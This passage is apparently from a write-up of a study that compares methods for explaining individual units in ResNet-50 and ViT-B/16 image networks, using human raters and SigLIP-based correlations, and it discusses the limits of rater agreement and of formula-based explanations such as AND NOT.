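The researchers also ran a check that doesn't use correlation. For each class in three other image collections, they picked the ResNet-50 unit whose explanation best matched the class name and measured how well that unit detected the class. Linear Explanations had the highest AUC on all three (0.787, 0.746 and 0.727), but on the last, Places365, it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001. These results support the ranking, but not a large lead for the top method.

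DnD and MAIA didn't outperform the simpler methods. The researchers attribute this to overly specific descriptions, which fit only the strongest activations, and to uneven quality. MAIA produced one of the best explanations they show, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't check against a photograph.

All the average correlations are low. Rating errors probably account for some of this, but the scores were also low when SigLIP supplied all the labels. The explanations may describe most of these units poorly. One ResNet-50 unit, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could fit it well.

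Raters also agreed with each other less in the main study than in the validation test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.40 in the validation test, 0.27 for the ResNet-50 explanations and 0.19 for the ViT-B/16 explanations. Their error rate may therefore have been higher than the 23% the Bayesian rule assumes, although vague explanations would also lower agreement. When three of the authors rated a sample of the validation images, their agreement was 0.77. Better raters might help most with descriptions such as "Alpine ibex", because many people couldn't tell an Alpine ibex from another mountain goat.

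### Where the mask-based methods stood

The raters did not judge Network Dissection or compositional explanations. Both appeared only in an automated comparison, where SigLIP supplied the labels and the researchers selected five single-concept methods for the human study. These are some of the correlations from that comparison.

| Method | Concepts per unit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
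| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 (3 in each of 5 ranges) | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Linear Explanations | 1 | 0.241 | 0.297 |

The comparison puts the mask-based methods at a disadvantage. Their concepts came from Broden, which lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish. The ViT-B/16 units also return one number per image, so the researchers copied that number to every position to make a grid. They acknowledge that the methods aren't meant to be used this way, and that Network Dissection might do better on lower layers or on networks trained on Places365.

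To predict an activation from a clustered explanation, the researchers add up the midpoints of all the ranges whose formulas fit the image. If an image fits the formulas for both the lowest and the highest range, the prediction is the sum of the two midpoints, although a single activation can't be in both ranges. This could happen often, because a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey" fits almost any photograph. The low score may therefore be partly due to adding the midpoints.

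### How should a rater judge AND NOT?

Having people rate formulas would require more than a larger budget, because AND NOT, like INVERT's AND, means something different for whole images than for pixels. For example, with pixel masks, the river in a photograph of a brown river under a blue sky matches "water AND NOT blue". A rater who looks at the whole photograph sees both water and blue, and could reasonably say that the photograph doesn't match.

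The automated comparison has the same difficulty. It multiplies the probability of the first concept by one minus the probability of the second. If SigLIP gives "water" 0.95 and "blue" 0.90, the formula gets 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and predicts almost no activation for the river. A unit's response to brown water would then count as evidence against a formula that describes the unit correctly.

If raters were asked about each concept separately, they wouldn't have to work through the formula's logic, but their answers wouldn't show whether the blue is in the water or the sky. This would also cost more, with a length-3 formula coming to $6.48 at $2.16 per concept. A single rater with a 23% error rate would answer all three questions correctly only 46% of the time. Raters could instead outline the region for each concept, which would preserve the formula's original meaning, but outlining takes much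 longer than the one second per image that made this study affordable.
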